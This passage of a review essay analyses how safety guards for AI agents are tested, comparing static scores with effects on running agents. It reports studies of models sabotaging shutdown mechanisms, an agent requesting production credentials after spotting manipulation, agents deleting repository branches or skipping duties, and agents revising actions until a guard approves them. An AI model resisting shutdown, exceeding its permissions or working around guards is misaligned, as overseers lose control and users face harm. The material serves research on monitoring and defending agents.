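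An agent can also have a low attempt rate because it rarely uses its tools. Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden call in 20% of runs, while the other five models did so in 67% to 79%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models attempted a forbidden one 76% to 89% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's advantage to tool avoidance. This may be too harsh, because making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request. Testing Claude on legitimate requests would show whether it avoids tools in those cases too.

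The harness also matters, as HarnessRisk's varying rankings of models suggested. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four text benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. Two harnesses changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

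Some individual results changed much more than the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, the harness that splits questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of the overall effect came from the measurement, because splitting a multiple-choice question often removed the answer options. The benchmarks also scored text rather than actions. Still, Gringras reasonably concludes that testers need to evaluate each configuration.

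The provider with four models and three harnesses would therefore need to test all 12 agents, not just the four models, and repeat the tests when the instructions or tools change. That is more work than the simplest version of the argument implies, but far less than testing 384 systems.

### Attempts and intent

Even when the conditions are clear, an attempt alone doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues more generally that more than one disposition can explain the behaviour seen in a sample of conditions. An agent might pay a forged invoice because it doesn't recognise the forgery, because it puts the user's request above the rules, or because it thinks it is being tested.

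Experiments on shutdown show how researchers can separate such explanations. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined a similar setup in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. Partway through the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a message that requesting the next one would shut down its machine. The team counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even listing the files in a folder.

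Gemini complied in 7% of runs. When the team warned it in the initial instructions that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, the figure rose to 84%. The team then stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in every run when they added to the message that a newer model would replace it, and in every run when the shutdown came after the maths was finished. The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, but they didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

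A commenter on the post objected that the clearer instruction may have outweighed the reasoning that leads a model to avoid shutdown. If so, that reasoning could reappear in situations nobody had thought to cover. One of the researchers replied that pursuing a goal from the prompt is much less worrying than having a goal that persists across contexts. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect a clear enough instruction to work in this case.

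The resistance was not limited to one model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. How often they did so depended on how clearly they were told to allow shutdown and where that instruction appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers use to set an agent's general rules.

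Scoring rules can add to the confusion. One test in *Propensity Inference* (2026) required the agent to report a security incident to humans. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised that it was being tested and refused to take part. The run counted as unsanctioned behaviour because the model hadn't reported the incident, even though it hadn't tried to hide anything.

An agent may also attempt an action expecting something to stop it. In one run from Cartagena and Teixeira's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a request as an attempt to manipulate it but still requested four production credentials, reasoning that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The guard blocked these calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

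Harmful attempts deserve attention even when their cause is unclear, because an agent that wrongly relies on a missing guard can expose a password just as an agent that means to steal it can. The cause matters more when choosing a fix, since clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding but might do little about a goal that persists across contexts.

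## The case for evaluating a guard on its own

A guard has a much narrower task than the agent it checks. To pay a forged invoice, an agent has to find the invoice, read it and choose a tool to pay it. The guard only has to allow or block the proposed payment, regardless of why the agent requested it. There is usually a right answer, which a tester can write down in advance.

A guard can also judge an action that nobody carries out. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is unsafe, a tester who wants 100 unsafe actions has to let the agent take about 100,000, and some of the 100 may do real damage. A static test needs only the text of those actions. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its models took too much initiative. In one, a model deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, a model attempted to migrate a live database. A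 tester can check whether a guard would now block those commands without running them.

Real incidents are scarce, however. Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions, but that is nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Its 1,000 synthetic examples allow a tighter estimate, but only of the miss rate on invented attempts.

Fixed examples also allow fair comparisons, because an evaluator can give the same examples to two guards, or to a guard and a person. Anthropic compared Claude Code's auto mode with manual review, partly in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, and claims auto mode did at least as well on every measure.

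A developer can prove that some guards work, as well as test them. A rule such as "block any payment over £500" is simple enough for a programmer to prove that the code enforces it for every amount, including amounts that no tester tried. Nobody can offer a comparable proof for a guard that is a language model.

### Checking authority outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that some checks have to happen outside the model because it lacks the information to make them. They distinguish harmful content from harmful actions. Disinformation, they say, is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn from examples not to write it. (Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email suggests that the harm in a text can also depend on context.) But a command to delete user 7731 isn't harmful in itself. The harm depends on whether the user authorised the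 deletion, and on whether the instruction came from the user or from a document that an attacker had altered.

In Li and Zhao's notation, auth(a) is the authority that an action a exercises, and A is the authority that the user granted. An action goes too far if auth(a) is not contained in A. If the user allowed a payment of up to £240 to the plumber, for example, a request to pay £2,400 falls outside A. They call an action aligned only if it does what the user intended (competence, C), stays within A (restraint, R) and is free of an attacker's control (resistance, B):

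S*(a) = C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a)

Many safety benchmarks record only whether the model refused and whether it should have. They would give the same score to an agent that tidied a folder with a tool limited to that folder and to one that did the same with a tool that could access the whole account. Li and Zhao's measure of restraint would distinguish between the two agents.

The evidence comes from earlier studies. In one, a model trained to reject injected instructions carried out planted requests to delete an account in 78% of attacks, whereas the base model without this training refused. Models trained this way also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. In another study, frontier models without such training kept to the least authority necessary on under 15% of ordinary requests, partly because the broad tools required fewer details than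 the narrow ones and so were easier to call.

Li and Zhao conclude that a monitor outside the model should hold a record of what the user granted. It would compare each proposed action with that record, then permit the action, narrow it or ask a human.

The claim that no training could make a model's actions safe, because the information is missing from its input, goes too far. A developer can write the user's permissions into the prompt. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, did something similar with the rules for an airline agent. In 52% of tasks, GPT-4o broke rules that software could have checked, and GPT-5 did so in 20%. The newer model evidently made better use of the same text. But violations in 20% of tasks are still far too many for an agent that handles money, so there is still a practical case for an outside check.

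The monitor has its own difficulty, because somebody has to specify what the user authorised. "Pay the plumber's invoice" doesn't settle whether the agent may also pay a late fee. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem, along with how many false blocks are acceptable. They also suggest that a monitor would let developers remove the model's trained defences. That seems unwise, since any unauthorised action the agent attempted would then take effect whenever the monitor failed.

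An example used to test a guard has to include what the user authorised, because otherwise nobody can tell whether, for instance, a payment of £240 is safe.

### How a static test works

In a static test of a trained guard, researchers compare its verdicts with labels they treat as correct. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces a family of such guards. Each example is a complete record of a run, including the user's request, the agent's actions and the tool results. The label is "unsafe" if any step was unsafe, even if the final reply looks harmless.

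In one run, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list has three people with that name. The agent guesses that the user means a coworker and sends the money. Its final message truthfully reports a successful payment, so a guard that read only this message would find nothing wrong.

The laboratory tested its guards on ATBench, a set of 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs, all of them synthetic. Four language models voted on the labels. They agreed unanimously on 273 runs, and people checked a fifth of those. Human experts reviewed all of the other 227. The published percentages for the smallest guard, which has four billion parameters, correspond to these counts:

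| Label | Guard's verdict: unsafe | Guard's verdict: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (250 runs) | 239 | 11 |
| Safe (250 runs) | 25 | 225 |

*Recall* is the share of unsafe runs that the guard flags, here 239 of 250, or 95.6%. The miss rate is the remaining 4.4%. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, 239 of 264, or 90.5%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe runs that the guard flags, 25 of 250, or 10%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor others, calls this the false alarm rate and says a monitor should keep both it and the miss rate low.

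Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This guard's F1 is 93.0%. But a guard can get a fairly high F1 by flagging too much. On ATBench, a guard that flagged every run would make the agent useless, yet it would have recall of 100%, precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. Llama Guard 3, an older guard for checking chat content, flagged 17 of the 250 unsafe runs and none of the safe ones, for an F1 of 12.7%. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately would show that the first guard flags every safe run and the second misses most unsafe ones.

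AgentDoG's scores also depend on the examples used to test it. Its developers produced ATBench with the same method as the guard's training data, but with different tools. The guard's recall was 98.0% on R-Judge and 77.3% on ASSE-Safety, two older benchmarks.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports a jailbreak guard's miss rate separately from the attack success rate, because the model may still refuse what the guard lets through. It also measures how much the guard slows down replies, which recall and precision don't capture.

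### Whole runs and single steps

A guard that judges a run only after it ends can help with audits, but it can't stop a payment to the wrong person. To block an action, a guard has to judge it before it happens, using an incomplete record of the run. *ToolSafe* (2026) therefore includes a static test in which guards judge single tool calls.

A guard that judges complete runs well may not judge single steps well, and vice versa. *StepGuard* compared AgentDoG's smallest guard, which has four billion parameters, with the general-purpose model it was trained from. The training raised the average F1 on complete runs but lowered it on single steps. One possible reason is that a complete record often shows the consequences of an unsafe step, while a guard that judges the step in advance has to foresee them. StepGuard's model, which is the same size, averaged an F1 of 84.1% on single steps, the highest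 among the agent guards compared.

### Omitted duties

Most tests of guards cover forbidden actions and leave out omissions, which Feng and colleagues found to be more common. They built a static test for omissions from 240 recorded runs of coding agents. In half of the runs, the agent finished with one to five duties undone, such as deleting a temporary file of private data, and in the other half it had done them all. The guard has to list the missing duties.

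None of the 14 existing models tested found even half of the omitted duties. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with recall of 48.97%, but it gave a complete and correct list in only 9.17% of the runs with omissions. The best of the three existing guard models found only 5.60% of the duties. Llama Guard 3 reported no omissions in any run, so it scored 100% on the runs that had none, which again shows why a tester needs both kinds of example.

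Duties that arose early were harder to find. Across five of the stronger models, average recall was 42.82% when the first duty arose within four actions of the end and 25.48% when more than 16 actions followed it. The task is also hard for people. Two experienced engineers reviewed the labels separately and agreed on the full list in 82.2% of cases before discussing their differences.

The low scores of existing guards aren't surprising, since their developers trained them mainly to recognise forbidden behaviour. But they show that a good score on forbidden actions is little evidence that a guard can detect omissions. Feng and colleagues trained their own guard on 40,000 synthetic examples. It found 57.52% of the duties and gave a complete and correct list in 21.67% of the runs with omissions. They then let the guard advise a coding agent when the agent first tried to finish a task. With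 this advice, 28 of 186 solutions passed both the functional and the safety tests, compared with 12 without it.

The timing of a guard's advice matters because an omission produces no tool call to intercept. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that checks, before each tool call, whether the agent has skipped another tool it should have used. If so, the guard sends the agent feedback. After two failed retries, it blocks the call and alerts a human. This could catch a payment made without an identity check, because the payment call triggers the guard. But if an agent should delete a secret key at the end of its work, there may be no later call to trigger the guard, so the guard has to run its check when the agent tries to stop.

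### Rare events and false alarms

Half the runs in ATBench are unsafe, but a deployed agent should behave safely most of the time. This greatly affects precision, the share of a guard's alarms that are correct. For example, a guard might have a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and monitor an agent that takes one unsafe action per 1,000. Among a million actions, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms would be correct, or about 9%. On a test set that was half unsafe, the same guard would have a precision of 99%.

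If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of actions that are unsafe, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

False alarms also add up over a task. If errors are independent, the chance that this guard, with its 1% false-positive rate, wrongly interrupts a task of 50 safe actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep that chance to 1%, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 5,000. Real errors may well cluster, since a guard that flags one step of an unusual but legitimate task may also flag the next. Fewer tasks would then be interrupted, but those tasks would be interrupted several times. A second guard would add its own false alarms.

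Published precision figures depend heavily on the assumed value of π. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of when guards should intervene, a language-model guard had recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Its precision was 60% on a test set in which 8.1% of cases were unsafe, a share the study presents as realistic. If one case in 1,000 were unsafe, its precision would be under 2%. A second guard, which looked for fixed patterns, had recall of 86% but a false-positive rate of 78%. Its precision was 8.9%, so a case it flagged was barely more likely to be unsafe than the average case in the test set.

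*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, also assumes that about 8% of cases are unsafe. It acknowledges that this is the rate of malicious user requests, used as the closest available substitute for the rate at which models misbehave. Even under this assumption, no model it tested balanced misses and false alarms well enough for reliable use. A better estimate of π requires running the agent and counting its attempts at misconduct, so static tests of guards must be supplemented with tests of agents.

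Claude Code's classifier shows how developers can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. According to the blog gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls. Adding the slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on synthetic attempts to send data out from 1.8% to 5.7%. If one call in 1,000 were unsafe, the second stage would raise precision from about 1% to about 19%. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block at least one call in about 18% of sessions with 50 safe calls, again assuming independent errors. A false alarm is less disruptive here than with a guard that ends the run, because the agent can try another approach.

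Low precision is not always a reason to reject a guard, since stopping one theft may justify ten needless confirmations. But a person who has approved ten harmless payments may not read the eleventh request carefully, and a static test can't measure that loss of attention.

### Rules in place of trained judgement

The software developer Simon Willison wrote in March 2026 that auto mode had not convinced him, because protections that rely on AI don't behave predictably. He trusts a sandbox more because it uses fixed rules to limit access to files and network connections. He also quoted a warning from Claude Code's documentation that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier lacks context about the environment. Li and Zhao's argument also concerns this missing information.

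A developer can't enforce a rule until somebody states it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 85% stated no requirement that anyone could verify. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety instructions, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven stated rules that a tester could check, and the other five were unclear.

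Unstated rules can produce contradictory labels. One benchmark for customer-management agents has a task in which the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, and another in which it is supposed to answer an almost identically worded question. No single rule fits both labels, so a guard's score on such examples would be hard to interpret.

Software can often enforce explicit rules. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for three kinds of agent and judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, would be enough for 88 of those. The enforceable share was 42 of 51 for the airline agent and 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant, but only 34 of 57 for a medical-records assistant. The medical figure is the least certain, because language models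 wrote those requirements. Fixed rules mostly could not enforce requirements about tone, invented information or the order of a conversation.

The researchers then ran the agents with the rules in their prompts. The guards only recorded violations in one condition and blocked them in the other.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, recording only | Task success, recording only | Task success, blocking |
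|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Blocking didn't reduce task success in any of the four comparisons. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps by identifying the broken rule, so the agent can try something else. The evidence that blocking improves success is weaker. GPT-5's gain on the airline test was one task out of 50, and neither airline result was statistically significant. The medical agent's gain was significant against the version in the table, but not against a version with the benchmark's original tools, which succeeded in 64% of tasks.

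### What a proof covers

Hong and colleagues report violations in 0% of tasks when blocking is on. This figure follows from the design and was not measured, since the guards reject every call that breaks a rule they enforce. That guarantee is stronger than any test result, but it covers only the enforced rules. In the medical experiment, the guards enforced 23 of the 57 requirements, so the agent could break any of the other 34 and the reported rate would still be 0%.

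The in-car benchmark's own rule-following score, which relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when the guards blocked violations. The remaining 0.03 could reflect mistakes by the judge or a rule that the guards didn't enforce.

A rule can also fail to match its purpose. The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could instead block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A programmer could prove that the code enforces this, but a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would get no compensation.

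Finally, a proof applies only to actions that reach the guard, and *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) shows that this coverage depends on where a developer places the guard. A trained guard's static score has the same limit. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of Claude Code on 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old branches, which varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Opus labelled the resulting 253 actions, with some human checking. The system let through 115 of the 142 actions that it should have blocked, or 81%. These scenarios don't represent everyday use, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary sessions. But only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, and the published error rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached it. Even a perfect classifier would have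 missed those 51, or 36% of the actions that needed blocking.

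## Does a guard's test score predict its effect on an agent?

Some developers use a guard's static score to decide whether to deploy it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes developers who retrain a guard in rounds and deploy each new version if its F1 score is high enough. This practice makes sense only if a guard with a better score also prevents more harm when connected to an agent.

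To check this, researchers have to test the same guard both on its own and with an agent. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer.

### A static test of 324 actions

The requests in the study are harmless, and the danger comes from the state of the computer. In one task, a user asks the agent to export a spreadsheet, but a file with the default name already exists and the agent could overwrite it. In another, the agent has to upload changes to a software project from a folder that also contains a secret key.

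The researchers made 45 such tasks by adding hazards to 40 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use. They kept the instructions unchanged and left a safe way to complete each task. They chose only original tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete, so failures were less likely to reflect a lack of skill.

The static test uses 324 proposed actions. The guard receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Either of the last two labels blocks the action. People assigned the correct labels using the same information.

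Only 58 of the actions came from the tasks with added hazards, and another 49 came from ordinary OSWorld runs. For the other 217, the researchers interrupted a run and had Gemini 3 Pro Preview invent a new task and propose the next action. In 105 of these, they asked it for something subtly unsafe.

Gemini was also the best of the four guards tested, with 79.9% accuracy and a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.80. GPT-5.1 came second with 63.3% and 0.62. Gemini's lead may owe something to its having written two-thirds of the examples. Its accuracy also varied greatly by source:

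| Source of the actions | Actions | Labelled unsafe | Gemini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 49 | 0 | 100% |
| Invented, with no request for harm | 112 | 19 | 83% |
| Invented, with a request for subtle harm | 105 | 88 | 84% |
| Tasks with added hazards | 58 | 21 | 50% |

No guard had a macro-F1 above 0.48 on the tasks with added hazards. GPT-5.1 was more accurate than Gemini on these tasks (57% against 50%), but with 58 examples the difference could easily be due to chance.

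### The same guard in 45 tasks

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran the agent on all 45 tasks, with and without the Gemini guard. When the guard blocked an action, it gave the agent a reason, and the agent could propose a different action. The task ended if the guard blocked three proposals at the same point.

Without the guard, the agent completed 62.2% of tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the guard, safe completions stayed at 62.2%, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, and the remaining 4.4% of tasks were halted. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

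| | Safe | Unsafe | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the guard | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| With the guard | 28 | 15 | 2 |

The guard changed the outcome of only three tasks. One went from unsafe to safe, one from unsafe to halted, and one from safe to halted, so the number of safe completions stayed the same.

Three changes are too few to establish a benefit. Two tasks no longer ended unsafely, and none changed the other way, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, two changes would both be improvements a quarter of the time by chance. Agents can also act differently when they repeat a task, and the researchers report no repeated runs, so some of the changes might have happened without the guard.

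The results also don't show that the guard has no benefit. With two improvements in 45 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such tasks in which the guard prevents an unsafe completion is 0.5% to 15%. At 15%, the guard would eliminate about 40% of the unsafe completions.

A larger test could narrow this range. If every change were an improvement, the test would need at least six changes to reach significance at the usual 5% level. At the observed rate of two in 45, researchers would need about 180 tasks for an 80% chance of seeing that many.

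### Different actions from those in the test

A guard with 79.9% accuracy on a static test prevented only two of 17 unsafe completions. The mix of examples in the test explains much of the gap.

Counts estimated from the published scores indicate that the Gemini guard blocked all 107 unsafe actions that Gemini had invented, though it labelled 19 of them unrelated rather than unsafe. It blocked only about three of the 21 unsafe actions from the tasks with added hazards. Its miss rate was zero on the invented actions, about 86% on the others, and about 14% overall.

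In general, if attempts come in several kinds, each with its own miss rate mₖ and making up a share wₖ of the total, then:

miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

In the static test, 84% of the unsafe actions were invented ones that were easy for the guard to catch, whereas in the 45 tasks the agent ran, all the unsafe actions were its own. The miss rate in the effect-rate formula (attempt rate × miss rate) was therefore much higher than the guard's overall test score implied.

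At the overall miss rate of 14%, we would expect two or three of the 17 unsafe completions to remain with the guard on. At a miss rate of 86%, we would expect about 15, which is the number that remained. With samples this small, such a close match is partly luck, and the 21 actions came from runs of the same tasks. An unsafe run may also contain several unsafe actions, while the static test counts each action separately. Still, the comparison suggests a static test can be informative if its examples resemble what the agent attempts.

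Other guards also do worse on unfamiliar examples. DeAction, one of the four guards in the study, reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers introduced with it, but 58% on the 324 actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Its false-positive rate was almost the same on both (9% and 10%), so greater leniency alone does not explain the extra misses.

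### Blind spots that the guard and agent share

A running agent also filters the cases that reach its guard. If the agent detects a hazard and avoids it, the guard has nothing to block. The guard therefore receives mostly the hazards the agent missed, and these may be the hardest for the guard too.

Suppose an agent faces 100 hazards and avoids 80, and a static test on all 100 gives its guard a miss rate of 20%. If the agent and guard fail independently, the guard misses four of the agent's 20 attempts, and the effect rate is 4%. If they fail on the same hazards, the guard misses all 20, and the effect rate is 20%. The agent's attempt rate and the guard's static score are the same in both cases, but the guard's miss rate on the agent's own attempts, which the formula uses, is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second.

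Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the guard and the agent in their study shared blind spots, even though they were models from different companies. The two may have lacked the same information. For instance, a file dialog might not show that a file already exists. An agent that looks only at the dialog could then overwrite the file, and a guard that sees the same screen could approve the action.

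The evidence for shared blind spots is indirect, because the added hazards may be hard for any model to recognise. A tester could separate the two explanations by writing unsafe actions for the 28 tasks that the agent completed safely. If the guard caught many more of these than of the agent's own unsafe actions, shared blind spots would be the more likely cause.

### Feedback and retries

A guard judges an action once in a static test, but in a running system that allows retries, a blocked agent may propose a safe action or another unsafe one that the guard also has to catch.

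Let m be the chance that the guard misses an unsafe proposal, and s the chance that the agent's next proposal after a block is also unsafe. With up to three proposals, the chance that an unsafe one gets through is:

m × [1 + (1 − m)s + (1 − m)²s²]

This assumes that the guard's errors are independent. If the guard also approves every safe proposal, a guard with a 20% static miss rate could have any of these results once the agent attempts something unsafe:

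| Chance that a revision is also unsafe | Unsafe action gets through | Agent continues safely | Task halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| 100% | 49% | 0% | 51% |

Retries don't change the share of runs with an attempt, but they can raise the miss rate per run. The increase would be smaller in practice if guards usually recognised a hazard again after recognising it once.

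In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), who work for the company that develops the guard, tested four agents on scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. Unsafe tool calls took effect in 10.6% of runs with no guard and 7.7% when the guard checked each call. The rate was 7.1% when the guard also returned its objections so that the agent could revise its plan.

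The overall reduction from 10.6% to 7.1% was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the part that came from revision was not (p = 0.614). The paper reports 1,600 runs per condition, 400 per model, but every individual model's rate is a multiple of 0.4%, which fits 250 runs per model. In that case, each condition would have had 1,000 runs, and revision would have reduced the number of unsafe runs from 77 to 71.

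In 31 plan revisions, the agents never switched to a different unsafe call. This suggests that s is low, although with only 31 revisions the true rate could be as high as 11%. The result also may not count agents that repeated the same unsafe call. The task completion rate is about 70% in the paper's text but 34% to 38% in a caption, though both describe it as stable across conditions.

Retries also let an agent change its answer until the guard approves it. Verma and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 426 written answers that the guard had scored too low to pass. When models simply tried again, 49.1% of the answers eventually passed, compared with 60.3% when the models also received the guard's criticisms. The guard graded the revisions, so a higher pass rate could mean better answers or just answers better suited to the guard. An agent that revised an action until a guard approved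 it could also end up with an unsafe action that the guard doesn't recognise as unsafe. Testers therefore need to check the final state of the environment as well as the guard's approvals.

The quality of the guard's explanation may also affect what the agent does next. A guard could correctly block a fraudulent payment but object to the amount when the real problem is the account number. The agent might then send a smaller payment to the same fraudster. A static test that scored only the verdict would count the block as correct. *EMBGuard* tests for this effect by grouping risky steps according to whether the guard correctly identified the hazard, the type of risk, both or neither, then scoring the agent's next action in each group.

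### Stopping a task and steering it

Two guards that block the same actions could have different effects if one ends the task and the other redirects the agent. Ending the task prevents any further harm but abandons the legitimate work. Redirecting the agent may preserve that work but gives the agent more chances to attempt something unsafe.

*AgentGuard* (2026), a study of a guard for coding agents, compared 300 guarded runs with runs of the same agent without the guard. Reviewers looked for unsafe behaviour that the guard prevented, unsafe behaviour that appeared only with the guard, and legitimate work that the agent left undone. In 55 of the guarded runs (18%), the agent abandoned work it could have finished safely. A static test could score all the blocks in those runs as correct and fail to detect the abandoned work.

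*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* measures detection and harm separately. Its agents carry out household tasks in a simulator, and the attacks try to make them do something dangerous, such as start a fire. The *bypass rate* is the share of attacks in which the guard never intervenes. The *hazard rate* is the share that end in the harmful outcome. Without a guard, an agent based on GPT-4o had a hazard rate of 47.74%. These were some of the results with guards, averaged over five kinds of attack:

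| Guard | Bypass rate | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboSafe | 7.24% | 5.75% |
| MADRA | 22.08% | 13.41% |
| Llama Guard, checking the instruction's text | 40.00% | 20.10% |
| AgentSpec | 80.47% | 35.55% |
| RoboGuard | 82.05% | 23.85% |

In 10 of the 12 configurations tested, the hazard rate was 44% to 61% of the bypass rate. This is roughly the range to expect if attacks that get past a guard succeed about as often as attacks on an unguarded agent.

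RoboGuard is an exception, with a ratio of 29%. It had the highest bypass rate of any guard, but five configurations with lower bypass rates had higher hazard rates. The researchers attribute this to its replanning, in which it tells the agent which rule a plan breaks and asks for a new plan.

The definition of bypass doesn't quite fit this explanation. If RoboGuard never intervened in 82.05% of attacks, it could have prevented harm in at most 17.95%. Assuming that attacks without intervention would have gone as they did in the unguarded runs, the hazard rate would have been at least 47.74% − 17.95% = 29.79%, but the reported rate is 23.85%. The bypass figure therefore probably includes attacks in which RoboGuard rejected a plan and then approved a revised one. If so, it isn't a miss rate, because some of those attacks ended in a safe plan.

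A guard's intervention doesn't guarantee safety either. For one kind of attack, RoboSafe's hazard rate (4.35%) was higher than its bypass rate (4.01%), so at least one attack must have caused harm even though the guard intervened. RoboSafe checks actions one at a time during execution, so the agent may already have done damage when the guard intervenes.

RoboSafe had a low hazard rate, but it also intercepted 91.00% of safe instructions, and task completion fell from 64.77% without a guard to 11.33% with it.

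### Do static rankings hold up?

A static score could overstate how much harm a guard prevents and still identify the better of two guards. Developers could then use the score to choose a guard, but not to predict the remaining risk. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested only one guard with a running agent, so their results can't show whether static scores rank guards correctly.

*StepGuard* compared four guards in static tests and then in running systems. Every system used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent, and when a guard blocked a call, the agent received feedback so that it could revise the call. One static test used steps from AgentDojo, and the other used steps from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests. The last column gives completion of AgentHarm's legitimate tasks.

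| Guard | Static F1, AgentDojo steps | Attack success, AgentDojo | Static F1, AgentHarm steps | Harm score, AgentHarm | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.1% | – | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| ShieldAgent | 61.2% | 18.1% | 69.8% | 1.3 | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.6% | 12.3% | 65.9% | 14.0 | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard | 83.5% | 6.2% | 76.4% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 93.0% | 1.2% | 75.2% | 3.4 | 52.8% |

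On AgentDojo, the higher a guard's static F1, the lower the attack success rate, across all four guards. The order was the same on AgentDyn, a second prompt-injection benchmark, where attack success ranged from 20.0% with ShieldAgent to 9.3% with StepGuard. This is encouraging, but four guards would be in this order by chance one time in 24, and the results on the two benchmarks aren't independent. The static examples also came from AgentDojo, so they probably resembled the attacks in the running test.

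On AgentHarm, the guards' ranking by static F1 did not match their ranking by harm score. ShieldAgent had only the third-best F1 but the lowest harm score. It got that score by blocking so much that completion of legitimate tasks fell from 70.9% to 18.7%. The two measures can rank guards differently because only F1 penalises false alarms.

Recall alone wouldn't have predicted ShieldAgent's effect on the agent either. In static tests, ShieldAgent correctly flagged 96.4% of unsafe steps. If it had done as well on AgentDojo, attack success would have fallen from 25.1% to about 1%, but it fell only to 18.1%. In the static tests, ShieldAgent also wrongly flagged about 58% of safe steps. With four calls per task and independent errors, that rate would interrupt 97% of legitimate tasks. Yet on AgentDojo, the agent's success on legitimate tasks fell only from 89.7% to 85.3%.

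Retries could explain both discrepancies. An agent that rephrased a blocked call until the guard accepted it would complete more legitimate tasks and carry out more attacks than the static results imply. Another possible explanation is that the guard flagged fewer calls in the running system than in the static test. A log of the guard's verdicts would distinguish between the two.

Separate error rates were more helpful in a comparison of two versions of StepGuard's own model. Their static F1 scores were almost identical, at 81.9% and 82.1%, but the second version classified more safe actions correctly (78.4% against 75.3%) and fewer unsafe ones (86.4% against 88.3%). In the running system, it raised success on legitimate AgentDojo tasks from 85.3% to 90.7% and attack success from 0.9% to 1.2%. Both changes were in the direction one would expect from the separate rates, and would have been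 hard to predict from F1 alone.

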